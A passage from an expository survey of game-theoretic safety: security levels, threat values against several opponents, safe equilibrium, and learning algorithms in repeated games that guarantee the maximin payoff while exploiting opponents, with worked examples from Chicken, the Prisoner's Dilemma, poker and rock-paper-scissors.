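Tennenholtz's safety strategy uses the fast line with probability α/(1 + α) and the slow line otherwise. With many players, the others hurt the player most by splitting evenly between the lines, because if they crowd one line, the player gains more on the nearly empty line than it loses on the crowded one. Against an even split, the strategy earns about 4αX/((1 + α)n), so the equilibrium payoff is (1 + α)²/(4α) times the guarantee. This ratio peaks at 9/8 when α = 1/2. With many players, the strategy therefore secures at least about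 8/9 of the equilibrium payoff, even if the others coordinate against it.

The guarantee is weaker in more general settings. If the slow line can be arbitrarily slow, the best ratio Tennenholtz proves is 4/3, which he reaches by always using the fast line when α is below 1/3. With more than two lines, he proves a ratio equal to the average speed divided by the slowest speed. A single very slow line can make that bound useless, although a player could ignore that line.

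He also analyzes a sealed-bid auction in which the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. Each of n bidders has a value for the item drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and at equilibrium each bids (1 − 1/n) times its value. If the other bidders raise their bids to their full values, a bidder who keeps to the equilibrium bid wins less often but still makes at least 1/e (about 37%) of its equilibrium profit on average. This guarantee is narrower than a security level because it assumes that values follow the stated distribution and that nobody bids above their value. A rival who overbids could reduce the profit to zero.

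### Several opponents

The minimax theorem covers a single opponent. With two or more opponents, how low they can hold a player's payoff depends on whether they can coordinate. *Approximability and Parameterized Complexity of Minmax Values* (Hansen, Hansen and colleagues, 2008) analyses a type of game in which this matters. The player chooses A or B, and each of two opponents chooses 0 or 1. The table gives the player's payoff.

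| | Both opponents play 0 | Both play 1 | They differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A player who chooses A and B with equal probability gets 1/2 if the opponents match and 1 if they differ, so it guarantees 1/2. No other mix does better, because the opponents can both play 0 against a player who favours A and both play 1 against a player who favours B.

Opponents who share a coin toss can hold the player to exactly 1/2. Both play 0 on heads and 1 on tails, so the player gets 1/2 from either action.

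If the opponents must randomise separately, they sometimes fail to match. If they play 0 with probabilities p and q, A gives the player an expected payoff of 1 − pq and B gives 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q). To hold the player below 3/4, the opponents would need both pq and (1 − p)(1 − q) to be above 1/4, so the product of the two would be above 1/16. But that product equals p(1 − p) × q(1 − q), which is at most 1/16 because p(1 − p) and q(1 − q) are each at most 1/4. The opponents do best by tossing separate fair coins, which holds the player to 3/4.

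Hansen and colleagues call this second amount, 3/4, the threat value, to distinguish it from the security value of 1/2. The player cannot guarantee 3/4, because it earns that amount only by responding to probabilities that it does not know when it chooses. Azar, Feige and colleagues (2012), in *Mastering multi-player games*, point out that once a player has fixed its strategy, the most harmful reply is a single action for each opponent, which requires no shared coin. Opponents acting separately can therefore still play that reply.

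A player gets at least its threat value at every Nash equilibrium, as Azar and colleagues note, because the opponents randomise independently and the player best-responds to them. Every equilibrium of the A-or-B game therefore gives the player at least 3/4, whatever the opponents' own payoffs, although no strategy guarantees more than 1/2.

The shared coin lets the opponents catch the player half the time instead of a quarter of the time. *Team-maxmin equilibrium* (2016) shows that in a game where n − 1 of the n players form a team and each player has m actions, coordination can multiply the team's payoff by up to m^(n−2). This factor is 2 for the A-or-B game and 1,000 for a team of four with ten actions each.

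Testing a fixed agent against several opponents also requires considering the opponents' actions jointly. Suppose the agent always plays A and both opponents currently play action 1. Neither opponent can lower the agent's payoff by switching alone, so training the opponents one at a time could stop there, leaving the agent with a payoff of 1. If both switched, the agent would get 0.

### How hard the values are to compute

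The security level is still easy to compute with several opponents if the full payoff table is available. The linear program treats the opponents as a single player who chooses one action for each of them. The obstacle is the size of the table, since ten players with five actions each have nearly ten million combinations of actions.

The threat value is much harder to compute, even with three players. It can be irrational, whereas a linear program with whole-number payoffs always has a rational optimal value. Hansen and colleagues describe a game in which the player has three actions. The first pays 1 if both opponents play 0, the second pays 1 if the first opponent plays 1, and the third pays 1 if the second opponent plays 1. All other payoffs are 0. If the opponents randomise separately, each should play 0 with probability (√5 − 1)/2, about 0.618, which holds the player to (3 − √5)/2, about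 0.382. The player's security level is 1/3.

For three players with n actions each and payoffs of 0 and 1, Hansen and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard to approximate the threat value to within 1/n^c, for any fixed c above zero. No polynomial-time algorithm can therefore do so unless P equals NP. A rougher approximation takes less time, because each opponent can replace its best strategy with an even mix over a short list of actions and lose very little. The length of the list grows only with the logarithm of n, so a program can try all such lists in a time that grows faster than any polynomial in n but much more slowly than an exponential.

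Exact answers are even harder to compute. *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class* (2024), a catalogue of hard problems, includes deciding whether a player's threat value in a three-player game is at most 0. A 2019 proof showed that this is as hard as deciding whether an arbitrary system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers.

If opponents hold different private information, as in a card game, the security level becomes hard to compute too. *Team Belief DAG* (2022) proves that finding the best result for a team against one player is NP-hard in games written as trees, even if the teammates can agree on a joint random plan in advance. By the minimax theorem, the best result a coordinated team can guarantee also determines the lone player's security level.

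### Strategies from different equilibria

In a Nash equilibrium, each player's payoff is at least its security level. Each player is best-responding, so it does at least as well as its maximin strategy would against the same opponents, and that strategy guarantees at least the security level against any opponents. The argument depends on everyone playing the same equilibrium.

Hargreaves Heap and Seven construct a game with five actions per player and two equilibria, one with payoffs (4, 2) and the other with payoffs (3, 5). Each player also has an action that guarantees 2. If one player plays their action from the first equilibrium and the other plays theirs from the second, both get 0. If each player picks between the two equilibria at random with equal probability, the first player averages (4 + 0 + 0 + 3)/4 = 1.75 and so does the second, which is less than the 2 each could have guaranteed.

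Maximin strategies do not need this kind of coordination. A player with several of them can use any one without knowing which strategies the other players have picked, and still get at least its security level.

Some games that are not zero-sum also avoid the problem. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) proves that in security games, the guard-and-attacker models mentioned earlier, a defender can safely play a strategy from one equilibrium while the attacker plays a strategy from another. This result depends on the payoff structure of those models, so researchers have to prove it separately for any other kind of game.

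### Whether maximin play is too pessimistic

A maximin strategy prepares for opponents who want to hurt the player, even if hurting the player would also hurt them. Consider this game:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 10, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Down | 1, 2 | 1, 0 |

Down is the first player's only maximin strategy, and it guarantees 1. But the second player gets 2 from Left and nothing from Right, whatever the first player does. A first player who trusts the second to maximize its own payoff can choose Up and get 10. By choosing Down instead, the first player gives up 9 to protect against an opponent who would choose Right and get nothing.

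A low security level does not always mean that maximin play earns little. Azar and colleagues describe a game in which each of n players picks one of two actions, and everyone receives the number of players who picked the first. The maximin strategy is to pick the first action, which guarantees only 1 because the others could all pick the second. A player loses nothing by playing it, since it is also the equilibrium strategy, and it earns n if the others do the same.

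Hargreaves Heap and Seven show that cautious (maximin) players can do better than equilibrium players. In one symmetric game with three actions each and a single equilibrium, two equilibrium players expect 5.75 each, while two maximin players expect 6.125 each. When a maximin player meets an equilibrium player, the maximin player gets 5.75 and the equilibrium player 5.625. The maximin strategy guarantees 5.5, compared with 2.5 for the equilibrium strategy.

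This advantage does not hold in general. Among symmetric three-action games in which only the ranking of payoffs matters, Hargreaves Heap and Seven find that neither pair of players comes out ahead on balance. In games with two actions each, they prove that maximin play by both sides can never give both players more than every equilibrium does. Maximin players may also have a reason to switch strategies once they can predict each other. The payoff a player gives up by being cautious therefore depends on the game, and it is largest in games like the one above, where an opponent can do great harm but has a clear reason not to.

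### Safe equilibrium

Ganzfried (2022), in *Safe Equilibrium*, proposes a compromise between equilibrium and maximin strategies. Equilibrium strategies can earn extremely little if an opponent plays something unexpected, and he considers maximin strategies far too conservative against mostly rational opponents. He therefore assigns a probability, ε, to the opponent behaving as an enemy.

For a player choosing its own strategy against one opponent, a safe equilibrium has three parts:

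- With probability ε, the opponent plays whatever hurts the player most.
- With probability 1 − ε, the opponent plays a best response to the player's strategy.
- The player best-responds to the resulting mixture.

If ε is 0, this is a Nash equilibrium, and if ε is 1, the player uses a maximin strategy. In the full definition for two players, the opponent may also suspect the player of hostility, with a separate probability. With more than two players, each opponent has a separate ε, and one chosen player best-responds to all of them. In the game with Up and Down, Up earns 10(1 − ε) and Down earns 1, so the player should choose Up unless ε is above 0.9.

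Ganzfried stresses that an opponent that departs from equilibrium need not be foolish, since it may value the outcomes differently than the player assumed or have calculated a different equilibrium. The definition covers such opponents by treating them as hostile, which is cautious but does not require a model of their mistakes.

He proves that a safe equilibrium exists for every choice of probabilities. The proof splits each player into two, a hostile one and a self-interested one, and applies Nash's existence theorem to the resulting four-player game. He also proves that finding a safe equilibrium is at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium, for which no fast general method is known even with two players. Computing the security level of a two-player game, by contrast, requires solving only one linear program.

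In Ganzfried's tests on games with random payoffs, an exact algorithm took an average of 3.8 seconds for two players with 25 actions each. For three players, it took about 5 seconds with four actions each and nearly eight minutes with five. A faster approximate method took under two seconds for three players with 25 actions. The strategies it found fell short of the definition by 0.06 to 0.09 on average, in games with payoffs from 0 to 1.

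His first example is Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other:

| | Swerve | Straight |
|---|---|---|
| Swerve | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| Straight | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

In the mixed equilibrium, each driver swerves with probability 0.9. The maximin strategy is always to swerve, which guarantees −1, while swerving with probability 0.9 guarantees only −1.9. Ganzfried finds that the equilibrium strategy is also a safe equilibrium strategy when ε is at most 0.1, and that always swerving is a safe equilibrium strategy when ε is at least 0.1. The change comes at 0.1 because the opponent goes straight a tenth of the time in the mixed equilibrium. If the hostile share of the opponent is smaller than that, the self-interested part can go straight often enough to make up the difference. If it is larger, going straight is too dangerous for the player.

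Chicken also has more than one safe equilibrium. If the player always goes straight, a self-interested opponent will swerve and a hostile one will go straight, so going straight is still the player's best response as long as ε is below 0.1. This strategy is therefore part of a safe equilibrium, even though it guarantees only −10. A safe equilibrium does not necessarily protect a player from a low payoff, and players still have to work out which equilibrium to expect.

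In Ganzfried's second example, a defender protects one of three targets and an attacker picks one to attack. The table lists the three defender strategies he reports and adds the payoff each one guarantees, which follows from his payoff table.

| Probability of hostility (ε) | Defender's probabilities for the three targets | Guaranteed payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.314 (Nash equilibrium strategy) | 0.31, 0.47, 0.22 | −3.06 |
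| 0.314 to 0.569 | 0.44, 0.37, 0.19 | −1.77 |
| 0.569 to 1 (maximin strategy) | 0.61, 0.01, 0.37 | −0.96 |

The guarantee improves as the defender allows for more hostility. But as in Aumann's game, the maximin strategy guarantees the defender's expected payoff at the Nash equilibrium, here −0.96, whatever the opponent does. The case for a compromise is stronger in games such as Chicken, where the expected payoff at the mixed equilibrium is −0.1 and the security level is −1.

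The main practical difficulty is choosing ε. Ganzfried suggests basing it on prior beliefs about the opponent or knowledge of the field, and using larger values where lives are at stake, as in driving or national security. The recommended strategy can change abruptly at a threshold, so a player in Chicken who is unsure whether ε is 0.05 or 0.15 doesn't know whether to always swerve or to swerve nine times in ten.

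*Strategically Robust Game Theory via Optimal Transport* (2025) proposes a similar adjustable setting. Each player prepares for the most damaging opponent strategy within a chosen distance of the expected one. A distance of zero gives a Nash equilibrium, and an unlimited distance gives maximin play. In two-player zero-sum games the distance makes no difference, because equilibrium and maximin strategies are the same.

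## Safety as a requirement on learning in repeated games

Exploitability and the guaranteed payoff describe a fixed strategy. A learning algorithm changes its strategy as it plays, so researchers judge it by its average payoff over many rounds of a repeated game. They call the algorithm safe if its long-run average against any opponent is at least approximately the player's security level in a single round.

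### Consistency, regret and safety

Fudenberg and Levine (1995), in *Consistency and Cautious Fictitious Play*, require a learning rule to be safe and consistent. A rule is consistent if it earns at least as much as the best response to the frequencies of the opponent's actions when the opponent draws every action from the same fixed probabilities. A universally consistent rule does this against every opponent, including one that adapts.

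Shoham and colleagues point out that universal consistency is equivalent to having no regret in the long run. Regret is how much more the best single fixed action would have earned against the opponent's actual past play than the learner did. Having no regret in the long run means that the learner's total regret after T rounds, divided by T, falls to zero or below as T grows.

Fictitious play, a method from 1951, fails this test. It counts the opponent's past actions and plays the best response to their frequencies. In one version of matching pennies, a player guesses heads or tails and earns 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one. Guessing at random guarantees 1/2. But fictitious play does not randomise, so an opponent who knows the rule can predict every guess and choose the other side, leaving the player with nothing. Always guessing the side the opponent chose more often would have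 earned at least 1/2.

The same trick defeats any deterministic rule, so every universally consistent rule must sometimes randomise, as Fudenberg and Levine (1995) explain in *Conditional Universal Consistency*. Their variant of fictitious play makes each action's probability an exponential function of its payoff against the opponent's past action frequencies.

A short proof shows that vanishing regret implies safety. Let S be the security level, x* a maximin strategy, and ȳ the frequencies of the opponent's actions over T rounds. Then

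average payoff of the best fixed action = max over a of u(a, ȳ) ≥ u(x*, ȳ) ≥ S

The first inequality holds because a mixture of actions never earns more than the best of them. The second holds because x* earns at least S against any probabilities, including ȳ. The learner's average payoff is the best fixed action's average minus R/T, so it is at least S − R/T, and this bound approaches S as the regret per round vanishes. The proof also covers several opponents if ȳ gives the frequencies of their joint actions, and it does not use the opponents' payoffs.

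Safety does not guarantee low regret. A player who randomises uniformly in every round of rock-paper-scissors is safe, since the average payoff approaches 0 against any opponent. But if the opponent always plays Rock, always playing Paper would have won every round, so the player's regret grows by about 1 per round.

### Safe over a match, exploitable in a round

A safe learner may play a fully exploitable action in any particular round. Suppose an opponent plays Rock for 1,000 rounds against a learner that uses the tallying rule from counterfactual regret minimisation. The learner soon plays Paper almost every time, so its strategy for the next round has an exploitability of 1.

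If the opponent now switches to Scissors, the learner keeps losing for about 500 rounds, until Rock would have earned more than Paper over the whole match. By then the learner has won about 1,000 rounds and lost about 500, so its average payoff is still about 1/3, well above the security level of 0.

The two measures apply to different strategies here. The learner's complete rule, which specifies a response to every possible history, is a strategy for the repeated game, and its exploitability per round is close to zero over a long match. The learner's choice of Paper at round 1,001 is a strategy for a single round. If a developer stops the learning at that point and releases the current strategy as a fixed agent, the guarantee no longer holds, because the agent can't change its play when an opponent chooses Scissors.

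A safe learner can also have long losing streaks, because any early loss has little effect on the average payoff over a long enough match. Some algorithms meet the stricter requirement of limiting their total losses while exploiting a modelled opponent.

### Rationality and convergence

*Rational and Convergent Learning in Stochastic Games* (Bowling and Veloso, 2001) sets two requirements, rationality and convergence, on the strategies a learner settles on rather than on its payoffs. Rationality means that the learner settles on a best response if the other players settle on stationary strategies, which use the same probabilities in every round regardless of what has happened. Convergence means that the learner always settles on a stationary strategy. Bowling and Veloso's algorithm learns quickly while losing and slowly while winning. They proved that it is rational, and it converged in their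 tests on several games.

In *New Criteria and a New Algorithm for Learning in Multi-Agent Systems*, Powers and Shoham object that no learner can both remain rational and converge against every opponent. Bowling and Veloso therefore concentrate on convergence in self-play, where every player uses the same algorithm. The learner then has no guarantee against a different algorithm that keeps adapting. The rationality and convergence requirements also describe only the long run, so a learner could play badly for any number of rounds and still meet them.

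Settling on a stationary strategy can also lower a player's payoff. In Powers and Shoham's version of Chicken, a player gets 4 for daring while the other yields, 1 for yielding while the other dares, 2 if both yield and 0 if both dare. Players who take turns daring average 2.5 each. If both use the same stationary mixture, they average at most about 2.08 each.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma

Powers and Shoham's main objection to universal consistency is that it ignores how a player's actions affect the opponent's later ones. They illustrate this with the Prisoner's Dilemma:

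| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Defect | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

In this prisoner's dilemma, a player gets 1 more by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the other player does. Defecting guarantees a payoff of 1, which is the security level, while mutual cooperation gives each player 3. Two learners who always defect are therefore safe, but each gets only a third of what it would get if both cooperated.

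Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous action. A player who always cooperates with it earns 3 per round, while one who always defects earns 4 in the first round and 1 in every later round.

A regret-minimising learner ends up defecting. In each round where it cooperated, defecting would have earned exactly 1 more against the same action by the opponent, so its total regret equals the number of rounds in which it cooperated. Its regret per round can approach zero only if the share of rounds in which it cooperates does too, and its average payoff against tit-for-tat then falls to 1.

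A player who always cooperates with tit-for-tat and earns 3 per round has a regret of 1 per round, because defecting would have earned 4 against the same sequence of cooperative moves. But tit-for-tat would not have kept cooperating with a defector. The regret calculation holds the opponent's actions fixed, even though they partly depended on the learner's.

Fudenberg and Levine acknowledge the problem and consider their standard most natural when players are randomly matched with anonymous opponents. They also propose a stronger version that requires a learner to exploit simple patterns, such as an opponent alternating between heads and tails, but a learner that always defects still meets it.

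### Powers and Shoham's three criteria

In 2005 Powers and Shoham proposed criteria that apply only to payoffs and include a deadline. The designer first chooses a target class of opponents. For any tolerance ε and failure probability δ above zero, there must be a threshold T₀ such that, after any number of rounds greater than T₀, the algorithm meets each of these requirements with probability at least 1 − δ:

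- Targeted optimality: against an opponent in the target class, the average payoff is at least that of a best response to this opponent, minus ε.
- Compatibility: in self-play, the average payoff is at least V minus ε. Here V is the player's lowest payoff in any Nash equilibrium that no other equilibrium Pareto-dominates, meaning that no other is at least as good for every player and better for one.
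- Safety: against any opponent, the average payoff is at least the security level minus ε.

The threshold may grow no faster than a polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ, the number of outcomes and the payoff range b.

These criteria do not rule out mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium of the stage game, so compatibility requires a payoff of only about 1. If the target class contains only stationary opponents, defecting is also the best response to all of them, and an algorithm that always defects meets all three criteria.

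### The algorithm

Powers and Shoham present an algorithm for stationary opponents that combines a near-best response to the opponent's past play, the maximin strategy, and a bully strategy, which is the mixture that earns the most against an opponent who best-responds to it. In the earlier game where the first player could teach the second to play Right, the bully strategy chooses Up a third of the time, just often enough to make Right a best response. If the opponent breaks ties in the bully's favour, this earns about 3.67 per round, compared with 3 for always choosing Up.

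The algorithm works as follows:

1. Play the bully strategy for a set number of rounds.
2. During a second period, continue bullying while recent payoffs are close to what bullying should earn. When they fall short, switch with some probability to a near-best response to the opponent's past play.
3. Compare the opponent's action frequencies in the opening rounds with its most recent ones. If they are nearly the same, treat the opponent as stationary and choose a near-best response to its whole record.
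4. Otherwise, keep the bully strategy if it is still in use and earning enough. If not, best-respond in each round to the opponent's recent play.
5. For the rest of the match, check the average payoff at regular intervals. If it is more than a small margin below the security level, play the maximin strategy until the next check. Otherwise play the strategy from step 3 or 4.

The random switch in step 2 lets two copies escape a deadlock. In Chicken, both start by daring and earn nothing until one switches and yields.

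The check in step 5 provides safety. While the average payoff is too low, the learner plays its maximin strategy, which has an expected payoff of at least the security level and so raises the average back towards it. Between checks, the chosen strategy can lose only as much as one interval allows, and this loss becomes negligible in a long match.

Powers and Shoham state that T₀ is proportional to (b/ε)³/δ. Payoffs in the Prisoner's Dilemma range from 0 to 4, so b is 4. With a tolerance ε of 0.1 and a failure probability δ of 0.05, the formula gives (4/0.1)³/0.05 = 1.28 million rounds, up to a constant factor they do not give. Halving the tolerance multiplies the number of rounds by eight, while halving the failure probability doubles it.

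Safety alone can take far fewer rounds. If a learner's regret per round shrinks in proportion to b/√T, its possible shortfall from the security level drops below ε after a number of rounds proportional to (b/ε)². For the same payoffs and tolerance, that is 1,600 rounds, again up to a constant factor.

### The tournament

Powers and Shoham tested the algorithm with GAMUT, a program that generates many types of games. The entrants were their algorithm, six other learners and four strategies that do not learn. Each entrant played 200,000 rounds against every other entrant and against itself, and only the last 20,000 rounds counted.

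Powers and Shoham's algorithm had the highest average payoff against every opponent except itself. The bully strategy did better against it, because the algorithm always gives way to a bully and so gets the worse outcome in games like Chicken. In self-play it finished a close second to Hyper-Q, which occasionally reached outcomes with a high total payoff that their algorithm does not consider.

Powers and Shoham left out the first 180,000 rounds, so their results show how well the algorithms played after a long period of learning and exclude most of the payoff lost to exploration.

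### Guarded optimality

*A general criterion and an algorithmic framework for learning in multi-agent systems* (Powers, Shoham and Vu, 2006) extends the criteria to any number of players. It divides the players into those who use the algorithm, opponents from the target class, and everyone else, who may collude against the users. A set of payoffs is enforceable if the users can together guarantee it whatever the colluding players do, and if it gives each user at least its security level.

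An algorithm is guardedly optimal if, after an initial period of exploration, its users do nearly as well as they could have enforced. More exactly, with probability at least 1 − δ, no enforceable set of payoffs, with ε subtracted from each payoff, Pareto-dominates what they get.

The exploration period is necessary because some mistakes are irreversible. Powers and colleagues describe two opponents in the Prisoner's Dilemma that both start by cooperating. One defects forever once the agent defects, and the other defects forever once the agent cooperates. The agent's first move will make one of them defect forever, so no algorithm can do as well as possible against both. The criterion therefore compares an algorithm only with what is still achievable after exploration.

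With two players, guarded optimality reduces to targeted optimality, safety and a stronger form of compatibility. This stronger form requires two copies of the algorithm to reach a Pareto-efficient result, meaning that no other outcome is better for one player without being worse for the other. Mutual defection is not Pareto-efficient because mutual cooperation is better for both. Safety also rules out a result in which one copy always cooperates while the other always defects, since the cooperator would get 0.

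Each copy of Powers and colleagues' algorithm for stationary opponents first signals by playing one action for a fixed period and then another, so that the copies can recognise one another. They then adopt a joint plan that maximises their total payoff while giving each at least its security level, and they check for players who deviate from it. A copy that finds no partners among its adaptive opponents plays the maximin strategy.

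In two-player self-play on GAMUT games, this algorithm averaged 0.50, compared with 0.40 for the next best learner listed and 0.10 for maximin play. With four players the figures were 0.56, 0.34 and 0.02. Maximin players were safe but earned little. But the algorithm's large lead depends on the signal. A single copy facing two players of another kind also did less well, because it often had to fall back on maximin play.

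A second algorithm targets opponents whose actions depend only on the last k rounds. This class includes tit-for-tat, so a learner that meets the criterion must learn that cooperating with it yields a higher payoff. However, the algorithm's exploration period grows exponentially with k.

Safety can make a player easier to bully. In Chicken, a player whose opponent always dares gets 1 by yielding and 0 by daring, and 1 is its security level. A safe player must therefore yield to such an opponent in nearly every round, so an opponent who knows the player is safe can get 4 in nearly every round by always daring. Powers and colleagues conclude that two safe algorithms can never be best responses to each other in repeated Chicken.

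### Adding efficiency to security

*Satisficing Multi-Agent Learning* (Crandall and Goodrich, 2008) requires an algorithm to be both secure against any opponent and efficient in self-play, meaning that copies of it playing each other reach a nearly Pareto-efficient outcome. It studies agents that see only their own payoffs. Regret minimisers can be secure in this setting, but the paper finds that they tend to settle on inefficient outcomes.

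The starting point is an algorithm in which each agent has a target payoff. The agent repeats its action if its last payoff met the target, and otherwise picks an action at random. It then moves the target slightly towards the payoff it received. If two such agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma with high initial targets, their targets drift down as they try different actions. Once both targets are between 1 and 3, mutual cooperation is the only outcome that meets both, and the agents repeat it when they find it.

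This basic version is not secure in every game, and its efficiency depends on the initial targets. Crandall and Goodrich add occasional changes to the target. They report that the resulting algorithm, SALT, is provably secure in all games with a payoff table and efficient in the vast majority of them.

Crandall and Goodrich's security requirement is weaker than Powers and Shoham's because it uses the highest payoff that a single fixed action can guarantee, rather than the highest that a mixed strategy can guarantee. The two levels are the same in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In rock-paper-scissors, however, every fixed action can lose every round, so the required payoff is −1 and any algorithm meets it. Crandall and Goodrich accept the weaker requirement because learning to guarantee the mixed-strategy level appears to prevent an agent from being efficient.

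The weaker floor is easy to learn. Monderer and Tennenholtz, in *Dynamic Non-Bayesian Decision Making*, prove that an agent that sees only its own payoffs can reach it in almost every round without randomising. The agent records the lowest payoff each action has given so far and plays the action whose recorded payoff is highest. Once an action gives a payoff below the floor, its record stays below the floor, while the record of the action with the best guarantee never falls below it. The agent therefore gets a payoff below the floor at most once from each of its other actions.

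*Robust Learning for Repeated Stochastic Games via Meta-Gaming* (Crandall, 2015) applies both goals to games with many situations, where a learner cannot try every strategy. Its method, MEGA, chooses among a few ready-made strategies. Some propose a cooperative plan and punish departures from it, others adapt to the other player, and one is the maximin strategy. Including the maximin strategy preserves the security level of the full game, but the learner must still choose it when needed.

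In a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma with several moves per round, Crandall's best learner averaged 15.8 per round in self-play over 500 rounds, while counterfactual regret minimisation averaged 7.0. The regret minimiser had the highest average payoff in all three games he tested over the first 50 rounds, though, when cooperation was not yet established.

Efficiency does not determine how players should divide the gains. *Near-Optimal Online Egalitarian learning in General Sum Repeated Matrix Games* (Tossou, Dimitrakakis and colleagues, 2019) keeps the safety requirement and has two copies of its algorithm aim for equal gains above their security levels. In the paper's example, each player's security level is 0.3. The outcome with the highest total payoff gives one player 1.8 but the other only 0.1. By alternating between outcomes, both players can average just over 0.92.

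Tossou and colleagues present an algorithm that learns this solution even when payoffs are random and initially unknown. Its total shortfall after T rounds grows roughly as T^(2/3), and they prove that no algorithm can do substantially better. Reducing the average shortfall per round to a tenth therefore takes about a thousand times as many rounds.

### Loose floors and costly exploration

Hoang and Low (2013), in *A General Framework for Interacting Bayes-Optimally with Self-Interested Agents*, object that agents may not interact for long enough to benefit from such guarantees. Exploratory actions can greatly reduce an agent's payoff, and the maximin value may be far below what an agent could reasonably earn.

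In one game, two agents move along a chain of five positions. They advance if both choose action a and return to the start if both choose b. They earn 10 when both choose a at the last position and 2 when both choose b anywhere except the first. All other choices earn nothing. A hostile partner can keep choosing b at the start, so the pair never leaves it and the agent earns nothing. The security level from the first position is therefore 0. Since no payoff is negative, every algorithm earns at least this much, so a check like the one in Powers and Shoham's algorithm gives no protection against wasted moves.

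Hoang and Low's method starts with probabilities for how the other agent might behave, and its planning accounts for what it could learn from each action. In 100-step matches against 100 randomly generated opponents, it earned more than Powers and Shoham's algorithm in the chain game and in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. These tests favoured the method, because 100 steps is a tiny fraction of the match length Powers and Shoham had in mind, and the opponents came from the kind of distribution the method assumes. The method has no worst-case guarantee against an opponent unlike any covered by its initial probabilities.

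But a long trial period is too risky for some agents. In Hoang and Low's main test, a simulated car learns how another driver behaves as both approach a crossing. It gains 50 points for getting across and loses 250 for a collision, so one crash while learning cancels the reward from five successful crossings.

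## Exploiting an opponent within a limit on losses

In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy guarantees the game value but often wins little from a weak opponent. A best response to a model of that opponent wins much more if the model is right but can lose heavily if it is wrong. Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling measured these gains and losses in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies* (2007), using limit Texas hold'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes. They watched seven poker programs play, typically for 5 million hands each, estimated how often each program took each action, and calculated a best response to it in a simplified version of the game.

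The results are in thousandths of a small bet per hand, which are the same as the milliblinds per game (mb/g) of later poker papers because the small bet equals the big blind in this game. A player who folds every hand loses 750 mb/g. The best response to a weak program called A60 won 2,170 mb/g from it, while a near-equilibrium program won only 93. But the same best response lost to all six other programs and to the near-equilibrium program, by between 305 and 701 mb/g. Its heaviest loss was to A80, which is exploitable for more than 1,000 mb/g.

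### Epsilon-safe strategies

*Safe Strategies for Agent Modelling in Games* (McCracken and Bowling, 2004) proposed a limit on how much an agent may risk. A strategy is ε-safe if its guaranteed payoff is at most ε below the game value, or equivalently, if its exploitability is at most ε. An agent with a model of its opponent plays the ε-safe strategy that should earn the most against the model.

Suppose the model predicts that an opponent in rock-paper-scissors will always play Rock. For any ε up to 1/3, the best ε-safe reply is to play Rock with probability 1/3, Paper with probability 1/3 + ε and Scissors with probability 1/3 − ε. This wins 2ε per round if the prediction is right and loses at most ε per round if it is wrong.

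With a fixed ε, an opponent who sees through the agent could win ε in every round for as long as the match lasts. McCracken and Bowling's algorithm, Safe Policy Selection, therefore treats ε as an allowance and updates it after each round t:

new ε = old ε + f(t + 1) + expected payoff in round t − game value

The expected payoff is what the agent's mixed strategy earns on average against the action the opponent chose. The function f adds a small amount to the allowance each round. This amount is always positive, but its average must approach zero as the match goes on. The allowance starts at f(1), and McCracken and Bowling used f(t) = β/t, where β is the most that a player can fall below the game value in one round, which is 1 in rock-paper-scissors.

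The agent never risks more than its current allowance, and any expected loss reduces the allowance by the same amount, so its total expected loss can never exceed the sum of the top-ups. In rock-paper-scissors, this sum after 1,000 rounds is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,000, or about 7.5 points. The loss per round shrinks towards zero, so the algorithm has the average-payoff safety described in the previous section. But it is safe only as the number of rounds goes to infinity, because every top-up is positive and the agent can therefore end any finite match below the game value. The total possible loss also keeps growing, to about 14.4 points after a million rounds.

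McCracken and Bowling tested Safe Policy Selection on 24 programs from a rock-paper-scissors competition, each of which tried to predict its opponents. They let each program in turn recommend actions to Safe Policy Selection and entered the combination in a tournament against the unmodified programs. Scores rose significantly for 15 of the 24 programs and fell significantly for none. The weakest program, Peterbot, went from −19,674 points to 101, while the strongest, Iocaine Powder, went from 4,123 to 4,116.

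With the safeguard, a middling program's loss to Iocaine Powder fell from 519 points per match to 14. This still exceeded the limit of 7.5 because the limit applies to expected losses, and actual results also depend on luck. The safeguard occasionally reduced winnings. Knucklehead won 803 points per match from Peterbot without it and 279 with it, perhaps because Peterbot reacted differently to the altered play.

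Hedge, a regret-minimising algorithm, switched at random between uniform play and the program's recommendation. It also helped the weak programs, but it significantly lowered the scores of five of the stronger ones. Hedge could only mix those two strategies, whereas Safe Policy Selection could use any strategy that met the safety limit.

### Gifts

Ganzfried and Sandholm (2015) showed in *Safe Opponent Exploitation* that an agent can sometimes exploit an opponent and still expect at least the game value over a finite match, although they had earlier conjectured that this was impossible. Their agent risks only what the opponent has already given away through gifts, which are mistakes that lower the opponent's expected payoff against an equilibrium strategy.

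Ordinary rock-paper-scissors has no gifts, because every action earns the same against uniform play, so even an opponent who always plays Rock makes no gift. Safe exploitation is therefore impossible. If an agent departs from uniform play at any point in the match, an opponent can best-respond at that point and play uniformly the rest of the time, giving the agent an expected total below zero.

Gifts appear if the second player has a fourth action, Pass, that is worse than the other three whatever the first player does. The table gives the first player's payoff.

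| | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| Paper | 1 | 0 | −1 | 2 |
| Scissors | −1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

A sensible second player never passes, so the game value is still 0 and uniform play is still the first player's only equilibrium strategy. Now suppose the second player passes in round 1, and the first player's model wrongly predicts that the second player will play Rock from then on.

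| Round | First player | Opponent | Expected payoff | Allowance afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Uniform | Pass | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | Always Paper | Scissors | −1 | 1 |
| 3 | Always Paper | Scissors | −1 | 0 |
| 4 onwards | Uniform | Anything but Pass | 0 | 0 |

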